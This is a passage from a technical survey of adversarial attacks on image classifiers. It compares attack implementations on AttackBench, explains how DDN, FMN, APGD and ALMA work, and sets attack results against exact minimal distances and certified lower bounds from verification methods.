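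Because the scores depend on the hardest image, that image alone can change the gap between two attacks. If B had needed a change of 10 on image 5 and nothing else were different, ε₀ would be 10, and the scores would rise to 99.3 for A and 97.8 for B. The gap would shrink from nine points to less than two, although the attacks found the same changes on the other images. The scores are therefore better for comparing attacks on one network than for comparing results across networks. Cinà and colleagues nevertheless rank attacks by their average score over all networks, which gives more influence to networks where the scores vary more.

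Some published scores do not fit the formula. On C1, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it cannot have searched for a change. Its 5.2% success rate must come from images that the network already misclassified. Its score should then be 0, but the published L2 score is 66.2. Scores for implementations that failed on most images are therefore unreliable. The problem should not affect attacks that fooled the network on nearly every image.

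### How the leading attacks work

DDN and APGD tie for first in L2 on CIFAR-10, with an average score of 92.9, and FMN is fifth with 90.8. On ImageNet, DDN leads with 98.6. ALMA is outside the top five in L2 on both datasets but ties for the highest score on C1.

DDN stands for "decoupled direction and norm". Carlini-Wagner balances the length of the change against the penalty, but Rony and colleagues' DDN handles length and direction separately. The gradient only turns the change δ, and a simple rule sets its length:

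1. Add a step of length α along the gradient g: δ′ = δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂.
2. If the current image fools the network, reduce the permitted length ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale δ′ to length ε and clip the pixels to the valid range.

Suppose the boundary is 2 away in the current direction and ε starts at 1. After 15 increases, ε is 2.08 and the image fools the network. ε then drops to 1.98, which fails, and rises to 2.07. The search keeps crossing the boundary while the gradient steps turn δ towards a nearer part of it, and one run of 1,000 steps is enough.

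FMN, by Pintor and colleagues, works in a similar way but treats ε as an upper limit, shortening the change to ε only if it is longer. With the right projection, the same procedure works in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. FMN also adjusts ε by smaller amounts as the run proceeds. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) describes a schedule that starts at 5% per step and follows a cosine curve down to about 2.5% halfway through and almost zero at the end. This lets the attack find the boundary quickly and then locate it precisely.

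The original FMN also uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary before crossing it. Mura and colleagues removed this estimate from their version. In preliminary experiments, it had made the first steps more efficient but not changed the final result much.

APGD (Auto-PGD) is a fixed-budget attack by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SDM* that APGD adapts its step size as it runs, so the experimenter does not have to choose one. The first steps are 2ε long. At checkpoints, the attack tests whether the loss has risen in at least three quarters of the recent steps and whether the best loss has improved. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. With ε = 8/255, the step size can fall from 16/255 to 8/255, 4/255 and so on, until it is smaller than the 2/255 steps that Mądry and colleagues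 used.

APGD_t, a variant of APGD, targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. APGD and APGD_t take the top two places in L-infinity on CIFAR-10, with scores of 97.5 and 97.6. Cinà and colleagues point out that a fixed-budget attack with a good budget search can therefore compete with attacks designed to minimise distance.

ALMA, also by Rony and colleagues, keeps a weight on the penalty, as Carlini-Wagner does, but updates it during the run. It is based on the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation. The earlier one-dimensional example shows the idea. The boundary is at s = 2, the attack minimises s², and Carlini-Wagner needs c to be at least 4. In a textbook version of the method, a weight μ starts at zero. After each minimisation, the method raises μ in proportion to the distance still missing:

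| Round | Weight μ | Best s | Distance still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.875 | 0.125 |

In each round, the method minimises s² + μ(2 − s) + (2 − s)², then adds twice the missing distance, 2 − s, to μ. The weight μ approaches 4, the smallest c that works, and s approaches the boundary at 2. ALMA takes one gradient step between updates instead of completing a minimisation in each round, so the weight and the change improve together in a single run.

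ALMA's scores vary widely between networks. It scored 98.9 on C1 and 98.4 on C5, the highest L2 scores on those two networks, but 62.5 on C3 and 37.6 on C4. Its average over the five CIFAR-10 networks is 76, lower than the averages of some Carlini-Wagner versions, so a test on C1 alone would have been misleading.

### What the leading attacks have in common

Nearly all of the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient, either by dividing it by its length or by taking its sign. The step size then doesn't depend on the gradient's length, which can vary enormously during a search.

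The attacks in first place also change their step size during the run. Large steps help an attack reach the boundary but limit how close to it the attack can finish. PGD keeps its step size fixed within a run and still came fourth in L-infinity on CIFAR-10 with a score of 93.2, about four points behind APGD. The best attacks only occasionally use momentum or Adam, the optimiser in Carlini-Wagner.

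These patterns come from comparing complete attacks that also differ in other ways, so they do not show how much each ingredient contributes. Measuring that would require changing one ingredient at a time within the same attack.

### The classic attacks in L2

Each range below runs from the lowest-scoring library to the highest-scoring one. BIM, the basic iterative method by Kurakin and colleagues, is PGD without a random start.

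| Network | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | BIM | One gradient step | Highest score of any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, undefended | 65.3–96.0 | 51.4–96.1 | 34.2–97.4 | 44.3–45.5 | 98.9 |
| C2, certified defence | 44.0–60.3 | 19.5–68.9 | 13.6–71.5 | 45.1–45.6 | 88.7 |
| C3, adversarial training for unseen attacks | 44.8–95.2 | 45.2–87.3 | 0.7–95.0 | 25.6 | 98.0 |
| C4, less useful gradients | 58.0–79.0 | 66.6–80.3 | 40.4–82.2 | 37.8–38.6 | 95.8 |
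| C5, adversarial training with more data | 68.8–95.5 | 29.4–94.9 | 23.8–95.3 | 35.9–36.0 | 98.4 |

The best versions of Carlini-Wagner and PGD are within 1.3 points of each other on C1, C4 and C5. Carlini-Wagner leads by eight points on C3, and PGD leads by almost nine on C2. The best version of BIM scores higher than both on C1, C2 and C4 and is 0.2 points behind Carlini-Wagner on C3 and C5.

Choosing the best library separately for each network inflates every attack's score, so it also helps to average each implementation over all five networks. The best implementations average about 88 for BIM, 83 for PGD, 82 for Carlini-Wagner and 38 for the one-step attack. Many steps are therefore clearly better than one, but the difference between PGD and Carlini-Wagner is too small to support a general order.

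On C2, the best PGD version scored 68.9 and the Foolbox version of Carlini-Wagner scored 58.3. They fooled nearly the same share of images (99.9% and 99.6%), so PGD's lead must come from finding shorter changes. One version of Carlini-Wagner even scored slightly below the one-step attack on C2. However, C2 misclassifies about 61% of the test images before any attack, so these comparisons depend on the remaining 39%.

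AttackBench's result probably differs from Hoffman and colleagues' partly because AttackBench runs separate L2 versions of PGD and BIM instead of using sign steps. It also gives both attacks a budget search, whereas Hoffman and colleagues stopped PGD at the first success.

It is less clear whether the one-step attack also avoids sign steps in L2. The detailed L2 results list it as FGSM, but the summary of the weakest attacks uses FGM for L2 and reserves FGSM for L-infinity. Foolbox's documentation also names its L2 attack the "Fast Gradient Method" and its L-infinity attack the "Fast Gradient Sign Method". The L2 rows therefore very probably describe a step along the gradient itself. If so, the one-step attack scores about 45 on C1 even in the version that suits L2, and the sign version that Hoffman and colleagues ranked might do worse.

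### The classic attacks in L-infinity

Only two libraries, ART and AdvLib, provided an L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner:

| Network | Carlini-Wagner, ART | Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | PGD, all libraries | FGSM | Highest score of any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 42.3 | 61.0 | 77.4–96.9 | 56.2 | 99.5 |
| C2 | 69.2 | 77.0 | 93.4–95.0 | 84.1 | 97.8 |
| C3 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 85.1–97.3 | 62.1 | 99.0 |
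| C4 | 57.9 | 81.4 | 76.0–86.6 | 51.8 | 95.8 |
| C5 | 81.1 | 94.9 | 94.6–97.9 | 60.3 | 99.8 |

The best PGD version scored higher than both Carlini-Wagner versions on every network, and on C1, C2 and C3 even the weakest PGD version did. FGSM also beat both Carlini-Wagner versions on C2 and C3, so PGD ranks first on those networks, followed by FGSM and then Carlini-Wagner, which partly reverses the 2019 order.

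AdvLib scored 0.6 on C3 even though its attack fooled the network on every image, using about 600 queries for each. Nearly all of its changes must have been about as large as ε₀ or larger. The same code scored 94.9 on C5. AdvLib's L2 version of Carlini-Wagner scored 81.3 on C3, so the method can work on that network.

FGSM was designed for the L-infinity norm, and at least on C2 it comes closer to PGD in that norm than the one-step attack does in L2. Its result of 84.1 on C2 is within 11 points of PGD's best. On the other four networks FGSM is at least 34 points behind, which suggests that their boundaries curve too much for one direction to be enough.

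In their own L-infinity comparison, Carlini and Wagner found their attack and the iterated sign attack nearly equal. AttackBench shows that the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner is a poor choice with 2,000 queries and these two libraries. It does not show that the original result was wrong, because it used different networks, code and settings.

### Different code under the same name

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On C5, the best Carlini-Wagner and PGD versions are only 0.6 points apart in L2. But PGD scores 94.9 in TorchAttacks and 29.4 in AdvLib, even though both versions fooled the network on every image. On C3, BIM scores 95.0 in Foolbox and 0.7 in ART. A claim that one of these attacks beats another means little without the names of the libraries.

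Cinà and colleagues traced some of the gaps to particular choices in the code. In L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9 and ART's version about 26. ART starts the attack from five random points at each trial budget, while the original starts from one. The extra restarts, which normally make an attack stronger, used up queries before the search could reach smaller budgets, so the reported changes were too large.

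Some versions of Carlini-Wagner calculate the gradients of two logits separately and subtract them. Subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient with one backward pass instead of two. For L2 attacks on C1, ART's version made 475 forward passes and 1,524 backward passes and scored 84.8, while AdvLib's made 999 of each and scored 96.0. The TorchAttacks version stopped after about 400 queries and scored 65.3.

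AdvLib's APGD and the original also used different losses. The original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number does not change this ratio. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version scored 95.9 in L2 and 97.0 in L-infinity, while the original scored 36.2 and 39.1.

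Liu and colleagues give an example of how cross-entropy can mislead an attack. They compare two changed versions of one image, both within 8/255 of the original:

| | Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy | Does it fool the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | no |
| Second version | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | yes |

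Maximising cross-entropy can lead an attack to an altered image that the network still classifies correctly, even when another version would fool it. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, which can fall while the rest is spread over many wrong classes without any of them overtaking it. Carlini-Wagner avoids this problem because its penalty compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class.

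But the loss cannot fully explain the ImageNet gap. For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original APGD with cross-entropy scored higher than AdvLib's version on four of the five networks, including 81.1 against 70.6 on C2. Which loss works better seems to depend on the network.

How the code enforces a limit can matter just as much. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a cap on the change to any one pixel value to three L1 attacks. Applying the cap at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attacks' success than clipping only the finished change. With APGD on an ImageNet transformer, a tighter cap raised the success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%. The looser limit already permitted every change that the tighter cap allowed, so the original search had missed some that worked.

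Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. The original code of one attack crashes if it cannot find a misclassified starting point for every image, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashes during its projection step. An implementation that runs normally but returns larger changes than necessary is more dangerous than one that crashes, because the error is harder to notice and makes the network look more robust than it is.

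### Is equal cost the right test?

Without a common limit, almost any attack can look better by running longer. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that internal restarts and searches over settings give an unfair advantage to attacks that use more computation. Papers that introduce new attacks often compare them with older ones under unequal conditions. When every attack is limited to 2,000 queries, a higher score means that an attack used its queries more effectively.

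This limit hurts Carlini-Wagner the most. If an experimenter divides 2,000 queries among ten values of c, each value gets about 100 steps. Carlini and Wagner found that about 1,000 steps were usually enough to come close to the final result.

An evaluator who wants to know how robust a network is has no reason to stop at 2,000 queries, since further search can only bring the result closer to the minimal fooling distance. For a single important network, a day of computation may be reasonable. AttackBench does not show which attack would find the smallest changes with 20,000 or 200,000 queries. Carlini-Wagner would probably improve, but so would PGD, because its ten trials also get only about 100 steps each.

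Giving every attack the same limit can also waste computation. Scionis and colleagues found that some attacks are worth running for only 100 to 200 queries, because further steps rarely make the input change smaller. An evaluator who combines several attacks can give the remaining queries to those that still benefit from them.

The number of queries is also only an approximate measure of computing time. In L-infinity on C1, ART's Carlini-Wagner and AdvLib's PGD used almost the same number of queries, but Carlini-Wagner took nearly nine times as long. For someone with limited computer time, running time may matter more than the query count.

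### Tuning and newer attacks

Default settings are another limitation, since they may suit one attack or network better than another. Mura and colleagues studied this by rebuilding the FMN attack so that its loss, optimiser and schedule for shrinking the steps can each be replaced, then searching for the best settings for each network.

Testing every combination of settings would take too long, so the search uses Bayesian optimisation. It first runs FMN with a few random settings and records the median size of the changes. It then fits a statistical model to these results, which predicts the median for untested settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Next it tries settings where the predicted median is small or the prediction is uncertain, and updates the model after each run. One example in the paper used 32 runs.

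On 12 robust networks, the tuned attack found smaller changes than the attacks it was compared with. The best settings can differ between networks, so each network needs its own search. The queries used for tuning would not count towards a limit of 2,000 per image, because tuning happens beforehand on separate images. Tuning might also move Carlini-Wagner or PGD up the AttackBench ranking, but the scores from default settings do not show by how much.

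Cinà and colleagues designed the benchmark to accept new attacks without rerunning the old ones. It stores every attack's distances, updates the best result for each image and recalculates all the scores. Adding a better attack can therefore lower an old attack's score, even though the old attack's results have not changed.

The AttackBench website, like the paper, covers 20 attacks and 102 implementations. *AttackBenchLib*, a newer software package by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, can also run SuperDeepFool, the attack that corrects its angle to the boundary, but the package's documentation gives no scores. Liu and colleagues report that their 2026 attack, SDM, is stronger than earlier gradient attacks such as APGD and uses computation more efficiently. SDM works within a fixed perturbation budget, so ranking it by distance would require a search over budgets.

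### White noise

AttackBench tests only attacks that use gradients, so it has no score for white noise. The evidence that white noise ranks last therefore comes from geometry and from the smaller experiments on shared networks.

An equal budget would help white noise, because an experimenter could try many directions instead of one. If finding the distance along each direction took ten forward passes, 2,000 queries would cover 200 directions. Near a flat boundary on CIFAR-10, the best of these would typically fool the classifier at about 20 times the minimal fooling distance, compared with about 82 times for a single random direction that approaches the boundary.

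## How close attacks come to the true minimum

A benchmark compares attacks with one another, so even the smallest change found may be far larger than the true minimum. For small networks, researchers have computed that minimum exactly. Good attacks on these networks typically find changes 5% to 20% larger than the minimum, and combining several attacks cuts the excess to a few per cent. For larger networks, the true minimum is usually known only to lie between an attack's result and a much smaller proven lower bound.

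### A network made of linear pieces

Exact methods exploit the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block of image networks. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns y = max(z, 0). It is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the logits are a linear function of the pixels, so the network is piecewise linear.

Within one piece, finding the smallest L-infinity change that fools the network is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of pieces, because n units that could be either on or off allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake give each such unit a variable that must be 0 or 1 and use a general-purpose solver to search the patterns.

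Take a unit that reads two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.4 and computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1. At the clean image z is −0.1, so the unit is off. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, z can move by at most 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 in either direction, which puts it between −0.6 and 0.4. Four inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ 0.4a
- y ≤ z + 0.6(1 − a)

When a = 0, the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0.4a force y = 0, so y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, y ≥ z and y ≤ z + 0.6(1 − a) force y = z, so y ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0.

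The constants 0.4 and 0.6 come from the range of z, so a narrower range gives tighter constraints. If each pixel may change by only 0.01, z stays between −0.15 and −0.05. The unit is then always off, and the solver needs no variable for it.

### Searching the pieces

If the small classifier has a second unit that outputs max(−z, 0), and the correct class leads by 0.6 − y₁ − y₂, there are two ways to fool it. With the first unit on and the second off, z must rise from −0.1 to 0.6, which takes a change of 0.14 in each pixel. With the first unit off and the second on, z must fall to −0.6, which takes a change of only 0.10, so that is the minimal fooling distance.

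A solver rarely has to examine every pattern, because it can use branch and bound. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a single linear program. The answer can't be larger than the true minimum, because every on/off pattern is still allowed. The solver then fixes one unit as on or off, solves both cases, and continues in the same way. It can discard any branch whose answer is larger than a fooling change it has already found. Once no branches remain, the smallest change found is the minimum.

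Other solvers check whether any change within a fixed radius fools the classifier. Reluplex, for example, either returns such a change or proves that none exists, and a binary search over the radius then finds the minimum.

Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether any change within a given distance fools a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, although many individual cases are easy.

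### Carlini-Wagner against exact minima

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) made the first of these comparisons on a network with about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy on MNIST. The researchers targeted each of the nine wrong classes for 10 images, giving 90 cases per norm. For each case, they used Carlini-Wagner to find a starting distance and Reluplex to search for a shorter one, to a precision of 0.001. They repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained version of the network.

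| Network and norm | Cases solved | Carlini-Wagner, mean | Exact minimum, mean | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Undefended, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The solver ran out of time on more than half of the L-infinity cases for the undefended network. Carlini-Wagner's mean distance was 0.063 over all 90 cases but 0.042 over the solved ones, so the exact results come mostly from images close to the boundary. The six solved L1 cases on that network are too few to support a conclusion.

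Some errors were also much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's result, and for one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network it was 21% to 47% shorter, depending on the target class. Carlini, Katz and colleagues attribute these errors to local minima. Gradient descent found the exact solution if they first moved the image slightly towards it, but first moving the image in a random direction did not help much.

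These experiments measured distance in L-infinity and L1, whereas Hoffman and colleagues ranked the attacks in L2. An exact L2 search is possible but needs a different type of solver because its objective is quadratic.

### Seven attacks against exact minima

The study by Marro and Lombardi is much larger and includes all four ranked attacks, although it measures distance in L-infinity and uses uniform noise. It covers 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, with nine small networks for each dataset. The solver was MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues, and the whole project took about 45,000 hours of processor time. The table gives the attacks' average excess over the exact distance at their most thorough settings.

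| Attack | Excess on MNIST | Excess on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| BIM | 10.9% | 20.0% (92% success) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel-Bethge, which follows the boundary from a misclassified image | 18.5% | 509% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Shortest change from any of the seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the four attacks rank as they did in 2019, with Carlini-Wagner closest to the true minimum, followed by PGD, FGSM and noise. On MNIST, PGD ranks first and Carlini-Wagner second. Another group of settings, with far fewer steps for most attacks, gave the same order on each dataset. Noise needed about 5 times the true minimum distance on MNIST and 13 times on CIFAR-10, so its last place does not depend on how well the other attacks performed.

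More computation did not always help. Brendel-Bethge's excess on CIFAR-10 was 509% with 5,000 very small steps, but 51% with 200 larger ones. The 5,000-step run probably ended before the attack had moved far enough along the boundary.

Adversarial training made the minimum harder to find. Marro and Lombardi trained six network designs with and without it, and the combined attacks had a larger excess on the adversarially trained version of every design. The largest excess was 8.8%, on an MNIST network whose undefended version had 4.5%.

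The excess was nevertheless quite regular. Averaged over the networks, a straight line fitted to the combined attacks' distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the exact distances. An evaluator who has some exact distances for a network could therefore correct most of the error on that network, though the same correction might not work on another.

These averages leave out images for which the solver could not prove it had found the minimum, about 12% of the MNIST results and 16% of the CIFAR-10 results. For one undefended CIFAR-10 design, the solver proved the minimum for only 56% of images. If images that are hard for the solver are also hard for the attacks, the true excess is larger than the table shows.

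### Fooling changes that PGD misses

Exact methods can also show how often an attack fails at a fixed budget. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their solver on the full MNIST test set for four networks with the same design, each trained for provable robustness at a different L-infinity budget. The last column below leaves out images that the network misclassified before any attack.

| Budget | Error rate under PGD | Exact error rate | Share of fooling changes PGD missed |
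|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.4, PGD failed to fool the classifier on 976 images for which a permitted change would have worked. This count does not measure how far PGD's distances were above the minimum. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD usually succeeded when the minimal fooling distance was well below the budget and that its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. PGD might therefore have succeeded on many of the missed images with only a slightly larger budget. Small errors in distance can still cause a large error in robust accuracy if many images have minimal distances just below the budget.

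### Lower bounds from bound propagation

When an exact search takes too long, a faster calculation can often prove a lower bound on the smallest change that fools the classifier. Bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel can take within a chosen radius and works out the possible range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, no change within that radius can fool the classifier.

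Interval arithmetic can prove the two-unit classifier safe only at radii below 0.06, although the true minimum is 0.10. At a radius of 0.05, z lies between −0.35 and 0.15, so the outputs are at most 0.15 and 0.35. The lead is then at least 0.6 − (0.15 + 0.35) = 0.1, which proves the classifier safe. At 0.08, z lies between −0.5 and 0.3, and the same calculation gives a worst-case lead of −0.2. The proof fails because the calculation adds the two maximum outputs, which cannot occur together.

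Treating the on and off cases separately removes the error. At a radius of 0.08, the lead is at least 0.3 if the first unit is on and at least 0.1 if it is off, so the proof succeeds. The CROWN family of methods instead bounds each unit's output between two straight lines, which preserves some of the connection between units that depend on the same pixels. In this example, this proves the exact bound of 0.10, but in larger networks the errors build up from layer to layer.

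The errors also grow quickly with the radius. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) measured how far α-CROWN, an improved version of CROWN, was from the exact worst-case lead on ten MNIST images. The average error was about 7% of the true value at a radius of 0.01 and about five times the true value at 0.1.

### Bracketing the minimum

A lower bound and an attack together give a range that contains the minimum. Suppose an attack on the two-unit classifier starts at a random point where z is positive. Following the gradient raises z, and the attack finds a change of 0.14. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.06, so the minimum must lie between 0.06 and 0.14.

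On real networks, the gap between the lower bound and the attack's distance can be much wider. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares PGD's distances with lower bounds from linear relaxations on ten MNIST images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds. If PGD found a change of 0.10, a fivefold gap would put the true minimum between 0.02 and 0.10. For networks trained to make such lower bounds easier to prove, PGD's distances were less than 1.5 times the bounds.

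Most of that uncertainty probably comes from the lower bound. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact targeted distances for 100 MNIST images on networks with two or three layers of 20 units, and the best certified L-infinity bound was less than half the true minimum. Attacks on small MNIST networks have a much smaller average error, so the true distance is usually near the upper end of the bracket. This could reverse for a network whose gradients are useless to the attack, because the attack's result might then be several times too large.

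### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing proves an L2 bound without analysing the network's units. It builds a new classifier, which adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the network's most frequent answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that if one class has a probability p above one half, no change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

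can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. The formula matches the earlier relation between noise errors and a flat boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case for a smoothed classifier.

The radius applies to the smoothed classifier, so it is not a lower bound on the smallest change that fools the original network. The proof also has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from a sample. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the sample shows only that p is above about 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. The method's main advantage is that it needs only the network's answers, so it works on networks far too large for an exact solver.

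### CLEVER estimates a bound without proving it

CLEVER also produces a number that looks like a lower bound, and it starts from a valid argument. If the correct class leads by 0.5 and the lead can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance, the network cannot make an error within 0.5/5 = 0.10. The two-unit classifier has these values in L-infinity, where its steepest slope is 2 + 3 = 5. The calculation gives this classifier's exact minimum because the slope has the same size everywhere.

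In a deep network the slope varies, and the argument depends on its largest value in the region. CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates that value from gradients at random points near the image. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima with an upper limit, and takes the distribution's endpoint as the largest slope (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). CLEVER then divides the lead by this estimate for each wrong class and reports the smallest result.

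If CLEVER's sample misses a small region with a steep slope, its estimate of the slope is too low and its estimate of the distance is too high. Goodfellow (2018) makes this objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* and concludes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking, which makes attacks overestimate the minimum, can therefore make CLEVER overestimate it too.

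*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and samples so many points that it will probably escape a small masked region. This makes some failures less likely but does not prove the estimate correct. The paper also accepts that layers without a usable gradient, such as one that rounds pixel values, need separate treatment. CLEVER and an attack can therefore both overestimate the true minimum, so it may not lie between their two values.

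### How large a network can be

The largest network in Marro and Lombardi's exact-distance study has 79,510 parameters, while ResNet-18, the deepest network in Hoffman and colleagues' comparison, has about 11 million. Finding the exact minimum is harder than determining whether any attack succeeds within a fixed radius, because the solver cannot restrict the pixels to a small range in advance and more units remain undecided. In L1 experiments, *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) could compute minimal distances only for its smaller MNIST networks.

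Tjeng and colleagues checked a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at a fixed radius of 8/255, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. This was possible because most units were always on or always off within that radius, leaving about 1,900 undecided on average. Training the network for provable robustness helped keep that number low, but the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered images. The effect of training is clearer in two MNIST networks with the same design. The one trained for provable robustness had 121 undecided units on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the one with adversarial training had 546 and took 136 seconds.

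Exact solvers still scale poorly in 2026. Li and colleagues ran one on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that its time rose almost exponentially with the number of undecided units. Many runs timed out at 2,500 seconds. Their own method, E-Globe, narrows upper and lower bounds on the worst-case lead at one radius until the gap is small enough for the user. Finding the minimum distance would still require a search over radii.

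Verification competitions now include much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists tasks on residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and on VGG-16, which has 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. A network's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved every task on it, and some of the VGG-16 tasks allow changes to only one pixel.

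The competition's vision transformers are much smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their tasks use a radius of 1/255 and leave out images on which PGD with 1,000 restarts could fool the model or a simple bound could prove it safe, so they contain only cases that neither method settles.

### From small networks to large ones

The exact results show that gradient attacks can come close to the minimum. On the networks tested, noise and FGSM were much farther from it than PGD or Carlini-Wagner. These results don't give an error margin for a large network. Five of the six designs that Marro and Lombardi tested have only one layer of ReLUs. Deeper networks can have many more linear pieces, which may create more local minima, but nobody can measure the effect without the exact minimum.

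When attacks work in similar ways, their agreement is weak evidence that they are near the minimum. PGD and BIM had almost the same average excess on MNIST, 11.0% and 10.9%, because they are nearly the same algorithm and tend to stop at the same local minima. Experiments by Carlini, Katz and colleagues with random first steps showed a similar weakness in restarts.

Agreement between different kinds of attack is more informative. Brendel-Bethge had a larger average excess than PGD on MNIST, but removing it from the group raised the combined excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack did. It evidently found shorter changes than the others on some images. Even so, two very different attacks, white noise and the iterated gradient attack, gave median distances within 13% of each other on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, and both were more than three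 times too high.

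## Defences whose apparent strength depended on the attack

The size of the change an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the classifier. A large value may mean that the decision boundary is far from the image, or that the attack missed a closer part of it. Several well-known defences looked strong for the second reason. Their inventors tested them with a standard attack, and other researchers later fooled the same kind of network with changes no larger than the inventors had allowed.

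### Jacobian regularisation

Hoffman and colleagues compared the four attacks while testing a defence of their own. The Jacobian is the table of all derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Jacobian regularisation adds the squares of its entries to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) · Σ (∂z_c/∂xᵢ)²

Here z_c is the logit for class c, the sum runs over every class and pixel value, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the correct class leads by m and the lead shrinks by k per unit of distance, a flat boundary lies m/k away. The penalty lowers k, while the cross-entropy keeps m from shrinking with it. Without the cross-entropy, training could reduce the penalty by dividing every logit by ten, which would make the Jacobian ten times smaller without moving any boundary.

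Computing the exact penalty takes one backward pass per class, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues instead take a random combination of the logits, differentiate it once and multiply the squared result by the number of classes. On average, this estimate equals the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long on MNIST and at most about twice as long on CIFAR-10.

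On MNIST, the penalty reduced the overall size of the Jacobian about thirtyfold, from 32.9 to 1.1, and left accuracy at about 99%. The fooling distances grew by a far smaller factor. Hoffman and colleagues say that a modeller can typically double them before accuracy on clean images drops much.

The MNIST networks with the penalty resisted white noise, PGD and Carlini-Wagner better than those without it. The penalty alone also beat adversarial training against PGD and Carlini-Wagner, but that training was mild, with FGSM changes of at most 0.01 per pixel.

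On CIFAR-10 the gains persisted under white noise and Carlini-Wagner, but the PGD results were mixed. At distances where PGD had already fooled many images, adding the penalty to adversarial training did not consistently help. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this may be an artefact. PGD overestimates the distance to the boundary, and the penalty simplifies the loss surface that the attack searches. If PGD overestimates less on the simpler surface, the measured gain would be smaller than the real one. They did not test this explanation, for example by running PGD with smaller steps and a search over budgets.

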